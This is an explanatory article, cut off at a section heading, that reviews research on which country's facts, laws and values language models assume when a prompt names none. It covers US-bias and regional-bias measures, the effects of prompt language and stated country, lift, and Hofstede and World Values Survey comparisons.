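# Which country and culture language models assume, and how prompt language and identity terms change it

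## What does it mean for a language model to assume a country or a culture?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these models further to answer questions and write on request, as ChatGPT does. Many requests depend on a country or culture that the user does not mention, so the model has to assume one.

The answer to "What is the emergency phone number?" depends on the country. It is 911 in the United States and Mexico, 112 in Spain and 000 in Australia. Asking in Spanish does not show which country the user is in. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that "911" is right for a user in Mexico but wrong for one in Spain.

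Another user asks about "unemployment insurance and its coverage", a prompt from Wang and Suresh's *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026). Who qualifies, how much the insurance pays and for how long depend on where the user lives. A model can ask which country the user lives in, compare several countries, describe only general principles, or give one country's rules.

A request for a short story about a nurse seems different, since no version of the story would be a mistake. But the nurse needs a name, which usually suggests a gender and an ancestry. The hospital has to be in some town, and if a patient worries about the bill, the story also assumes a particular health system.

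The questions about the emergency number and the insurance are underspecified prompts because their proper answer depends on a country or culture that they do not name. A small clue is enough to specify one. The scoring rules of *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, place the user in the United States if they mention Medicare or a W-2 tax form, and elsewhere if they mention the NHS. The country counts as unknown if there is no such clue.

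Models' answers rarely disclose that a gap in the question has been filled. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that left out the thing being asked about. Of 471 attempted answers, 27 (5.7%) stated how the question had been interpreted or noted that something was missing. About half of the attempted answers were wrong. Saying that a model "assumes" a country is shorthand for this kind of output and implies nothing about whether the model has beliefs.

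### Defaults and probabilities

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *v* is exp(*s*ᵥ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over the whole vocabulary. The program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

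A model's default is what it supplies most often when the prompt leaves a detail open, so identifying it requires counting many answers. Suppose a model answers the emergency question with 911 in 70% of cases, 112 in 20% and some other number in the rest. Its default is 911, but someone who asks once and reads "112" would wrongly conclude that the default is 112.

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, use "default" in the same way for logic puzzles with several correct solutions. They put each puzzle to six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and called the most frequent valid solution in 32 requests the default. For puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent one would have made up about 26% of the valid answers if every solution had been equally likely. The models' defaults made up 28 to 47 percentage points more than that. In the three models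 they studied most closely, the rarest solution made up 4 to 10% of answers when the models were free to give any solution, but the models found it at least 95% of the time when extra clues ruled out all the others. Puzzles are very different from questions about holidays or tax law, but the result shows that a model can be able to find an answer that it rarely gives.

Auditors can also find a default by counting replies across many different questions instead of repeating one prompt. They do this when they turn the randomness down, because the model then gives nearly the same reply each time a prompt is repeated. Wang and Suresh did this with 60 prompts, and Mor-Lan and colleagues took a single response to each question in each language.

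Training also affects how much the answers vary. A base model is trained only on raw text, while an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products, is a base model trained further to follow requests. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) sampled fifty answers to each of eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. On all eight, the instruction-tuned model settled on one topic more often than its base model did and named fewer topics overall.

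### What moves a default

Three kinds of cue can shift the answer even when the user doesn't ask for a particular country. One is the prompt language, the language the user writes in. It is a poor guide to where the user lives, since a Chinese student in Germany may well ask about German health insurance in Chinese.

Another cue is an identity term, a word or name that signals nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. Calling the nurse Nigerian, or naming her Fatima, may change the rest of the story. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) audits this effect with prompts that each fix one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and leave the model to fill in the others. The prompt language also affected the results. Stories in Hindi tended to link native citizenship with South Asian characters, and stories in Italian with European ones.

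Information about the user is a different kind of cue because it describes the person asking and may have nothing to do with the request. Some products pass it to the model automatically. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) simulates this by placing a short profile with the user's country before a creative-writing prompt, then checks whether the model's text mentions the country. The paper calls such a mention "location leakage".

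An audit has to measure a model's default assumption separately from its response to a cue. *DiSCo* (2026) first gives the model only the question, the instructions and the options, with no identity or cultural signal. Later conditions add information about the user, and any change is measured against that baseline.

### Locales, racialised groups and marked identities

A locale is a country or region with its own laws, measures and customs. Software engineers have long treated it as related to language but separate from it. *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web*, from the web standards body W3C, describes how a tag on a document or request can indicate a user's locale preferences, which programs use to format and display information. Spanish for Mexico and Spanish for Spain have different tags. A chat prompt normally has no such tag, and one language may be used in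 dozens of locales. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries, by Mor-Lan and colleagues' count.

Racial categories also vary from place to place. The Ontario Human Rights Commission uses "racialized group" for people whom a society treats as a race, and describes race as a set of socially constructed differences that can be based on accent, name, clothing or place of origin. The Canadian Human Rights Commission (2023) likewise treats race as a social construct with no basis in biology. As a result, no single list of groups fits every country. For example, a Mexican surname marks a character as Latino in a story set in Chicago but is unremarkable in one set in Guadalajara. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of generated text nonetheless used the categories of the US Census.

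Linguists call a category unmarked when speakers treat it as normal and leave it unsaid, and marked when they name it. For example, English speakers say "male nurse" far more often than "female nurse". Sociologists later extended the idea to social identities such as whiteness, which often goes unmentioned where white people are the majority.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) measures markedness in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, commercial image generators that rewrite a user's prompt before drawing anything. The researchers submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", in English with no place named, and then again with a country added, in a language of that country. They measured how much the rewritten text for each country differed from the rewritten text with no place named. The difference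 was smallest for the United States, making it the least marked context. Language alone does not explain this result, because the prompts for Britain, Australia and India were also in English.

The unmarked identity depends on the prompt language. Le Jeune and colleagues treat Christians as unmarked in seven of their ten languages and as a protected minority in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

### Lift

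Comparing groups of stories takes a number, and a common choice is lift: how many times more common a trait is in one group of outputs than in all outputs. In symbols, for a group *a* and a trait *b*,

Lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*b* | *a*) / P(*b*).

For example, a set of 1,000 stories, each about one nurse, might include 100 about immigrant nurses. If 30 of those 100 nurses are poor, and 100 of all 1,000 are poor, then poverty appears in 30% of the group and 10% of the whole set, so the lift is 30% divided by 10%, or 3. A lift of 1 means the trait is as common in the group as in the whole set. Le Jeune and colleagues keep an association only if its lift is at least 2 and it passes a test of statistical significance.

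Lift compares a group with a total that includes the group itself, so it understates how much the group differs from everyone else. In the example, only 70 of the other 900 nurses are poor, about 8%, so immigrant nurses are nearly four times as likely to be poor as the rest. Lift also doesn't reflect how common a trait is. A trait in 0.3% of one group's stories and 0.1% of all stories has a lift of 3 as well.

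Lift cannot detect a default that all groups share. If every nurse in every story is a woman, the lift of "woman" is 1 for each group. A trait found in 60% of all stories also can never reach a lift of 2, because it would have to appear in 120% of a group's stories. Auditors therefore need the percentages as well as the lift.

### Knowing a local fact and choosing to use it

When a model gives a user the wrong country's answer, it may lack the local fact, or it may have the fact and still answer for another country. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities (whether it can answer) from its propensities (how it interprets the question).

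*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

They then measured the gap in seven models, all since superseded, using two-option questions about topics such as common first names. They asked each model the questions in English after adding "I live in" and a country, and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali without naming a country. Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher in English with the country stated, and the largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. Putting a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the question closed much of the gap.

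That comparison changes the language along with the cue, so part of the gap may come from the model's poor Bengali rather than from a preference for American answers. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers about 80 models and 13 locales, found that local languages generally give better access to local knowledge, but that a model's weaker command of the language often hides this advantage.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, offer a cleaner test, in which the country can change while the question stays the same. Their 9,261 scenarios cover social customs in 75 countries, such as whether a host should open a present at once or set it aside. When the prompt named no country, 40 to 52% of the free-form advice from three open-weight models matched the documented local custom. When it named the country, 58 to 75% did. A country's name contains no information about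 its customs, so the gain must come from knowledge the models already had.

The same paper reports that models pick the right custom from two options far more often than they produce it unprompted, choosing correctly 76 to 87% of the time once the country is named. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing alone scores 50% on a two-option test. A simple correction for guessing lowers the three models' scores to roughly 51, 67 and 75%, compared with free-form scores of 58, 63 and 75%.

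Arif and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity just before the answer, with and without a country in the prompt. In all three models, naming the United States changed this activity less than naming any other country tested, so in that sense a prompt with no country resembles one that says "United States". These models are fairly small (8 to 27 billion parameters), and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

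### The 2024 study of holidays, songs and values

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in chat models in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*. They asked three OpenAI models, in English and ten other languages, to "list 10" public holidays, songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, historical events or mountains. Each list earned a point for every item that belonged to the culture of the prompt's language, which they checked using Wikipedia. For example, New Year's Day counted for every language, but Thanksgiving counted only for English.

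| Model | Average score out of 10, English | Average score out of 10, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| ChatGPT | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT, told which culture to use | 10.0 | 9.9 |

ChatGPT's Chinese-language list of holidays included St Patrick's Day, Halloween, Thanksgiving and the Fourth of July. Its song lists in languages other than English all scored zero. The newer models did worse than the older text-davinci-003, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to additional safety training, most of it in English.

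The last row of the table is the clearest sign that the models had the knowledge but did not use it. Adding "In the culture of" and the name of the language to the query raised ChatGPT's score from 1.4 to 9.9. A vaguer instruction to consider the culture associated with the query's language had no effect, and ChatGPT tended to reply that it had no specific culture.

Values were harder to change. The researchers gave the models statements from the World Values Survey, an international poll of beliefs, and placed the answers on the survey's two-dimensional map of countries. ChatGPT's answers in languages other than English were on average 0.39 from the position of those languages' speakers and 0.10 from that of English speakers. Naming the culture reduced the first distance only to 0.24. The pattern was less uniform on a second questionnaire, about politics, where the answers in Indonesian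 and Hindi were closer to the local position than to the English one.

The scoring treats each language as one culture, so it counts some wrong answers as right. If a user in London asks in English for public holidays and gets Thanksgiving, for example, the answer is scored as correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that speakers of one language can belong to different cultures, and leave the problem to later work.

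In audits from 2026, Mor-Lan and colleagues separate 49 locales within 12 languages, while Wang and Suresh record which country's law an answer applies, if any. Wang and Suresh tested newer models on legal questions and found that prompts in Chinese drew answers about China much more often than answers about the United States, the reverse of what the lists of songs and holidays would suggest. Le Jeune and colleagues studied fiction instead of lists, using about 650,000 stories from 23 models. The newest models in these audits are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced. The three models in the table are of historical interest only.

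## Which country's facts and laws does a model give when none is named?

Models often answer for the United States, even when the question is in another language. In a test of 32 models, the US answer appeared in about half of the responses to non-English questions, roughly twice as often as overlap with local answers would explain. Most of the excess came from responses that also gave a correct local answer. The prompt language strongly affected answers about law and public services. When asked these questions in Chinese, models from both American and Chinese companies answered mostly for China or for no country in particular.

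### The LocQA test

*Location Not Found* tested 32 models on LocQA, a dataset of 44 short questions whose answers differ between countries, such as when the fiscal year starts, how many seats the parliament has, what shape a stop sign is and whether drivers may turn right on a red light. Mor-Lan and colleagues presented the paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

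Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. A second annotator checked every translation and answer. This produced 2,156 answers, one for each of 44 questions in 49 locales. Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The United States, Canada and Switzerland each appear under two languages, so the 49 locales cover 46 countries. "Not applicable" can be a correct answer. For example, some countries have never had a president.

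The translators had to avoid words that implied a particular country, so in Hebrew they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", which means the Israeli one.

Mor-Lan and colleagues gave each model the question without instructions or examples. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and many smaller open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced their models with newer versions.

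Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which of the listed answers each response offered as correct. Human checkers agreed with 92% of 80 sampled judgments. The researchers also repeated the scoring with GPT-5-mini, and the two sets of US bias scores had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum.

### How LocQA measures US bias

Simply counting US answers would be misleading, because many of them are also correct elsewhere. In LocQA's answer key the legal drinking age is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be giving the local answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap that local answers alone would produce. For one prompt language,

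US bias = *n*/*Q* − *k*/(*Q* × *C*)

where *Q* is the number of questions and *C* the number of locales that use the language. The number *n* counts the questions whose response includes the US answer. The number *k* counts the local answers in the key that are the same as the US answer. The first term is how often the model gives the US answer. The second is how often it would do so if it picked a locale at random each time and answered correctly for that locale. A model's overall score is the average over the 11 languages other than English, each with equal weight, so that the 20 Spanish locales don't dominate.

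Suppose a language is spoken in four countries, A to D, and a model is asked two questions, one about the emergency number and one about the currency. Country A uses 911 and the other three use 112. Each country has its own currency, and none uses the US dollar. One of the eight local answers matches the US answer, so the expected frequency of the US answer is 1/8, or 12.5%. If the model answers "911" to the first question and names country B's currency for the second, it has given the US answer to one question out of two, and its US bias is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

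The formula has a weakness when several countries share a language. A model that listed the emergency numbers and currencies of all four countries would give complete and correct answers, but it would also score 0.375 because it mentioned 911. Languages with a single locale do not have this problem.

Models can also lower their US bias score by not committing to an answer. In 18% of responses, the scoring model found neither a correct local answer nor the US one, and this share ranged from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave more concrete answers tended to have higher US bias (a correlation of 0.80). The ranking of models stayed broadly the same without the empty responses, but a model that scores near zero may still be giving vague answers rather than correct local ones.

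### What the US answers look like

On average, US answers appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, giving a US bias of 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, a small open-weight model, to 0.42 for Grok 4. Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the US-centred responses into types:

| Type | What the response does | Example | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Adds the US answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for the international phone code, gives +82 for Korea, but also +1 and +81 | 17.5% |
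| Selection | Gives a US answer that is right in only some of the language's locales | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, gives 911 | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the US one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, gives 17 September 1787 | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the US | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, compares Spanish with English | 1.4% |

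By subtraction, about 16% of responses contained a US answer that was simply the correct local answer too.

Intrusion and erasure together make up 24% of responses, which equals the whole measured excess, and intrusion accounts for nearly three quarters of that 24%. In a case of intrusion, a user in Seoul might get the right code, +82, in a list with +1 and +81. The 50% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of non-English users get American facts in place of their own. Erasure is the clearest failure, and it happened in about one response in 15. Instruction-tuned models had higher US bias than their base models, and the bias rose along with the length of their answer lists.

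A model's choice of country is harder to judge, because 911 is the right emergency number for some Spanish speakers and the United States is one of LocQA's 20 Spanish locales.

### Countries that share a language

The second measure, regional bias, compares countries within one language. It is a form of lift that divides a country's share of the model's correct matches by the share expected if the model treated all the countries equally. A value above 1 means the country's answers appear too often, and a value below 1 means they appear too rarely.

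Shared answers need a correction here too. In the example, "112" is right in three countries, so each of them will match more often by chance than country A will. To calculate the expected counts, Mor-Lan and colleagues take each question, count how many locales have the same answer as the country in question (including the country itself), and add up these counts. The observed count is the number of questions for which the response includes the country's answer. The model that said "911" and named country B's currency gets these values:

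| Country | Expected count | Expected share | Observed count | Observed share | Regional bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 14% | 1 | 50% | 3.5 |
| B | 3 + 1 = 4 | 29% | 1 | 50% | 1.75 |
| C | 3 + 1 = 4 | 29% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| D | 3 + 1 = 4 | 29% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The model's overall regional bias is the average distance of the values in the last column from 1. It is 1.31 in this example, but the values are much less extreme with 44 questions.

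In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali.

Countries with more speakers of the language generally scored higher, but a country with ten times as many speakers as another scored only 0.19 higher on average. The logarithm of the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation between locales, while the plain number explained 14%. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that models act as "demographic probability engines". That is rather strong, since 59% of the variation remains unexplained, and a country's wealth or the amount of text it publishes online could also matter.

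The wording of the questions may also have contributed. When a phrase differed between dialects and no version was more official, the translators had instructions to use the one from the most populous country, so some questions may have contained a slight hint of Mexico or Brazil.

Regional bias can affect a model's wording as well as its facts. *P3B3* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in Portuguese, describes how models drift into Brazilian Portuguese even when the context suggests a user from Portugal. It links this to the large share of Brazilian text in training data. The two varieties differ in everyday vocabulary and forms of address.

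### Differences between topics

The two kinds of bias were strongest on different topics:

| Topic | US answers observed | US answers expected | US bias | Average regional bias (distance from 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 41% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Language | 69% | 46% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Holidays and calendar | 67% | 47% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Leisure and culture | 38% | 31% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
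| Law | 59% | 54% | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The "State and country" category covers more than half of the questions, including those on currency, parliament, plugs and the emergency number. Other countries' answers to these questions rarely match the American ones, yet the models gave the US answer four times as often as expected.

Mor-Lan and colleagues interpret the leisure and culture figures as a sign that, on such questions, models tend to favour the most populous country instead of defaulting to the US. The evidence for this is thin because the published list has only three questions on the topic, about the retirement age, the average number of children and whether the national football team has won the World Cup. With so few questions, a single unusual one can change the score a lot.

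The low US bias for law is also based on three questions, about jaywalking fines, paid holiday and pepper spray. More than half of the local answers match the US answer, so even a model that always gave the US answer could score no more than 0.46.

### Laws and public services in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh provide much better evidence about law. Their 60 prompts are short phrases such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" or "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", each in English and in Chinese, with the names of countries, agencies and statutes removed. Their subjects include tax, employment, health care, education, policing and data protection.

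The seven models were GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B from American companies, and DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B from Chinese ones. Newer versions have since replaced the first three. Each model answered every prompt under three conditions, for a total of 2,520 responses: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer.

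A bilingual annotator read all the responses without knowing which model wrote each one, and recorded the country whose rules each response mainly used. A response that mentioned the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American even if it never named the country. A second person recoded 150 of the responses and agreed on 83%.

| Instruction | Models made in | Prompt language | US | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
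|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29% | 0% | 1% | 35% | 35% |
| None | US | Chinese | 1% | 43% | 0% | 8% | 49% |
| None | China | English | 16% | 8% | 2% | 61% | 13% |
| None | China | Chinese | 1% | 62% | 1% | 19% | 18% |
| One answer only | US | English | 70% | 1% | 21% | 1% | 8% |
| One answer only | US | Chinese | 0% | 59% | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| One answer only | China | English | 81% | 1% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
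| One answer only | China | Chinese | 6% | 46% | 1% | 0% | 47% |

In all seven models, American and Chinese, English prompts drew more answers about the United States and Chinese prompts drew more about China, under all three conditions. When they had to give one answer, the Chinese models used US rules for English prompts more often than the American models did (81% against 70%), and Chinese rules for Chinese prompts less often (46% against 59%). When they were not told to give one answer, the Chinese models mentioned only China more often than the American models did in both languages, so the maker's country had some influence.

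Across all seven models, the instruction to give one answer raised the share of US answers to English prompts from 24% to 74.5%, but the share of answers about China to Chinese prompts only from 51% to 53%. Without that instruction, most answers to English prompts compared countries or stayed general. A large share of the answers to Chinese prompts stayed general even with it. The instruction to be helpful and concise had little effect on how often the models gave an answer for just one country.

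Individual models varied widely. Over all three conditions, Gemini 3 Flash applied US rules to 54% of English prompts and GPT-5.4 to 25%. Among the Chinese models, Qwen3.5 9B applied China's rules to 68% of Chinese prompts and Qwen3 8B to 38%. The estimates are rough because there were so few models. With no added instruction, the American models used China's rules 42.5 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English, with a 95% interval of 17 to 65 points.

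The effect may not come from language alone. Companies can add hidden instructions to models accessed over the internet, as Wang and Suresh note, and a translation is never an exact match. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One also contains *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), a procedure in mainland Chinese law. Some prompts therefore pointed to the mainland more clearly than their English versions pointed to any country. Whatever the cause, the practical result is the same for a Chinese speaker living abroad.

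These results differ from LocQA's, in which US answers were common in other languages, partly because the studies count answers differently. Mor-Lan and colleagues count a US answer even if it is one item in a list, whereas Wang and Suresh put responses that compare countries in a separate category. In Chinese, US rules replaced all others at a rate between 0 and 6%, close to LocQA's erasure rate of 6.5%.

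### Questions from real users

The questions in LocQA and the phrases in Wang and Suresh's study are artificial, and real users often write longer prompts with more clues. *WildSEEK* uses 3,077 English questions that people asked chatbots between 2023 and 2025, on subjects such as health, money and law. It tests whether responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite assume American laws, institutions or norms when the question gives no sign of a country, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

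About 9% of responses failed the check. Many of the questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have much the same answer in every country, so this rate is not comparable with the rates for Wang and Suresh's prompts, whose answers all depend on the country.

Web search did not help overall. The failure rate with search turned on was 13%. Only Gemini improved by a statistically significant amount, and the test could detect only improvements, not whether a model got worse.

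People who share a language with a much larger neighbour, as Canadians do, can be given that neighbour's rules. Wang and Suresh cite a report in the magazine *CanadianSME* that accountants in the 2026 tax season were correcting AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians. The report is anecdotal and doesn't show how often this happens. A model that applies American rules doesn't necessarily express American opinions. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported on a study in which leading models' answers agreed more with Canadian public opinion than with American opinion on subjects such as immigration and trust in government.

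### Medical guidelines

Changing the prompt language made much less difference in medicine than in law. For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 fictional cases in which American guidelines on brain and spine imaging conflict with French, British, Canadian or European ones. For example, American protocols for a suspected stroke start with a CT scan to quickly rule out bleeding, while French ones favour an early MRI.

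They asked each model which scan to order, first without naming a guideline and then with an instruction to follow a named one. Two neuroradiologists, one of them still in training, compared the answers with the guidelines. The table shows how many of the 30 cases each model answered in line with the guideline in question:

| Model | US guideline, none named, English | US guideline, none named, French | US guideline, named | Non-US guideline, named |
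|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 (US) | 27 | 26 | 23 | 11 |
| Mistral Large (France) | 27 | 24 | 24 | 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 (China) | 27 | 25 | 26 | 9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (US) | 19 | 18 | 15 | 1 |

The researchers tested the first three models in spring 2025, and all three are now old. MedGemma, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026, scored lower because it often recommended a scan that matched neither guideline.

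The French company's model followed American guidelines as often as the American one did. Asking in French reduced this only slightly, but some of the competing guidelines were British or Canadian, so French did not always hint at which one to use. These results contrast with Wang and Suresh's, possibly because a law clearly belongs to one country, while medical advice reads as if it applied everywhere.

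The last column suggests a lack of knowledge rather than a default. When the prompt only named the non-US guideline, the three larger models followed it in just 9 to 11 cases. When the full text was attached, they followed it in 24 to 27. They could apply the guideline when given its text, so they had probably not learned its contents well enough to follow it from the name alone.

### When the prompt names the country

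Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated their test with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" This makes any US answer that differs from the local one an error. They then calculated what share of each model's errors were US answers.

More accurate models had a higher share, with a correlation of 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70% of the answers right. Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that US bias persists as models improve and is more than a fallback for missing knowledge.

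The US share of a model's errors can rise while the number of US errors falls. Suppose one model gets 30% of answers wrong and a tenth of those wrong answers assume the US, while a better model gets 10% wrong and a fifth of those assume the US. The first gives a wrong US answer 3% of the time and the second 2%. The correlation shows that wrong US answers decline more slowly than other errors as models improve, which is a weaker claim than that better models are more biased.

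These mistakes are most serious in an emergency. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a study in which researchers posed as people at risk of suicide and wrote to chatbots, many of them in mental health apps. Scienceline, apparently covering the same study, reports that 23 of the 29 chatbots suggested emergency help. According to the university, most gave American emergency numbers at first, and just over half gave the right number after the researchers stated their location.

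## Do a model's values follow the language of the prompt or the country the user states?

A model's values mostly follow the country the user states. In direct comparisons, a sentence such as "I am from Mexico" usually changes a model's answers more than translating the question into Spanish does, and doing both has about the same effect as stating the country alone. Neither cue reliably makes a model answer as people in that country do. On legal questions, by contrast, a prompt in Chinese was often enough to draw an answer about China.

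"Values" here means the opinions and priorities that a model's answers express, for example about family duty or obedience at work.

### How a survey becomes a distance

Researchers usually start with a survey that people in many countries have answered. They ask a model the same questions, average its replies and compare the result with the human averages.

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, is one common choice. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used some of its questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. Researchers can use a model's answers to place it on the same map, and the distance is the gap between the model's point and a country's.

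The other common choice is VSM13, the 2013 version of a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions have five-point answer scales and produce scores on six dimensions: power distance (acceptance of hierarchy), individualism, masculinity (roughly, competitiveness), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Each dimension uses four questions. For individualism, the formula is

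Individualism = 35(*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35(*m*₉ − *m*₆) + *C*

where each *m* is the average answer to a question about the ideal job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of little or no importance). The questions ask about time for personal life (1), job security (4), interesting work (6) and having a job that family and friends respect (9). The constant *C* shifts the scores so that they fall roughly between 0 and 100.

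Suppose a model's averages are 1.5 for personal time, 2 for security, 1.5 for interesting work and 3 for respect. With a constant of 7, its individualism score is 35 × (2 − 1.5) + 35 × (3 − 1.5) + 7 = 77. The model's distance from a country is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores on all six dimensions.

The weights make this measure very sensitive. A one-point change in a model's average answer to one question changes the dimension score by 25 to 40 points.

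Researchers also choose the constants to fit the set of models they are testing, so adding a model can change every distance. An early version of a ten-model study, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), points out that Hofstede's own constants are unpublished, which rules out comparing absolute scores. The constant cancels out when researchers compare a model's scores on one dimension under two prompts, but not when they compare its score with a country's. A claim that a model is "nearest the United States" is therefore less reliable than a claim that its individualism score fell between two prompts.

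### Eight models on the VSM13

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave the VSM13 values survey to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Each model completed the survey 50 times as "an average person" and 50 times as an average person from each of six countries. Luther and Brown call a total distance below 90 a strong match and one between 90 and 120 a weaker match.

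When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closer to the United States than to any of the other five countries. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, was the closest to the United States, at a distance of 52. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. Mistral Large did not match any of the six countries.

The table shows how naming each country changed the distance from that country for two of the models:

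| Country | DeepSeek-V3.1, no country named | DeepSeek-V3.1, country named | GPT-5, no country named | GPT-5, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 98 | 87 | 83 |
| India | 168 | 81 | 187 | 128 |
| Iran | 154 | 126 | 202 | 203 |
| France | 153 | 209 | 205 | 159 |
| Japan | 252 | 98 | 255 | 253 |
| China | 258 | 180 | 237 | 181 |

Naming the country reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance across the six countries by 24% and GPT-5's by 14%. The paper reports 31% and 17% because it divides each reduction by the total after the change instead of the total before it. Llama 3.1 was the only model whose total increased.

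Naming Japan in the prompt brought DeepSeek-V3.1 much closer to Japanese answers but barely changed GPT-5's distance from them, even though GPT-5's scores shifted a lot. Its individualism score dropped from 78 to −4 and its indulgence score from 84 to −11, both below the bottom of the intended scale. Its masculinity score dropped from 68 to 22, although Japan's real score is very high. GPT-5 went too far on some dimensions and moved the wrong way on masculinity, which cancelled out its improvement elsewhere.

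No model strongly matched China when told to answer as a Chinese person, including the two from DeepSeek. GPT-5 was much closer to China when told to answer as an Iranian (84) than as a Chinese person (181), and DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to China when told to answer as an Indian (134) than as a Chinese person (180). Telling a model to answer as someone from a non-Western country may therefore produce a generic non-Western profile as much as that country's values. When told to answer as a French person, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France.

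*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, found similar unevenness for eight models and eight countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Naming a country often brought a model closer to it, but models that got closer had not always moved in the right direction. When no country was named, the models occupied a much narrower part of the map than the eight countries do. Using names as an indirect cue also influenced the answers, but less reliably than stating the country.

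### Language and country on the same surveys

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested the effects of prompt language and stated country on six OpenAI and DeepSeek models, using English and simplified Chinese. With English prompts that named no country, the models' average distance from China was 225. Switching to Chinese reduced it to 191, while naming China in English reduced it to 158. Doing both reduced it to 177, so naming China brought the models closer to China in English than in Chinese.

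GPT-4.1 was a clear exception to the average. When it was prompted in Chinese with no country named, its distance from China was 89, the only strong match with China in the study. Each condition had only 20 completed surveys, and the distances do not match those in the eight-model paper. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from the United States is 76 in this study and 52 in that paper.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested both cues more broadly, putting 63 questions from the Values Survey Module and the World Values Survey to ten models from 2024 or earlier. They asked the questions in 11 languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Stating a country brought the answers closer to those of its people than using its language did, and doing both worked no better than stating the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the answers leaned towards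 those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

### The audit of individualism and collectivism

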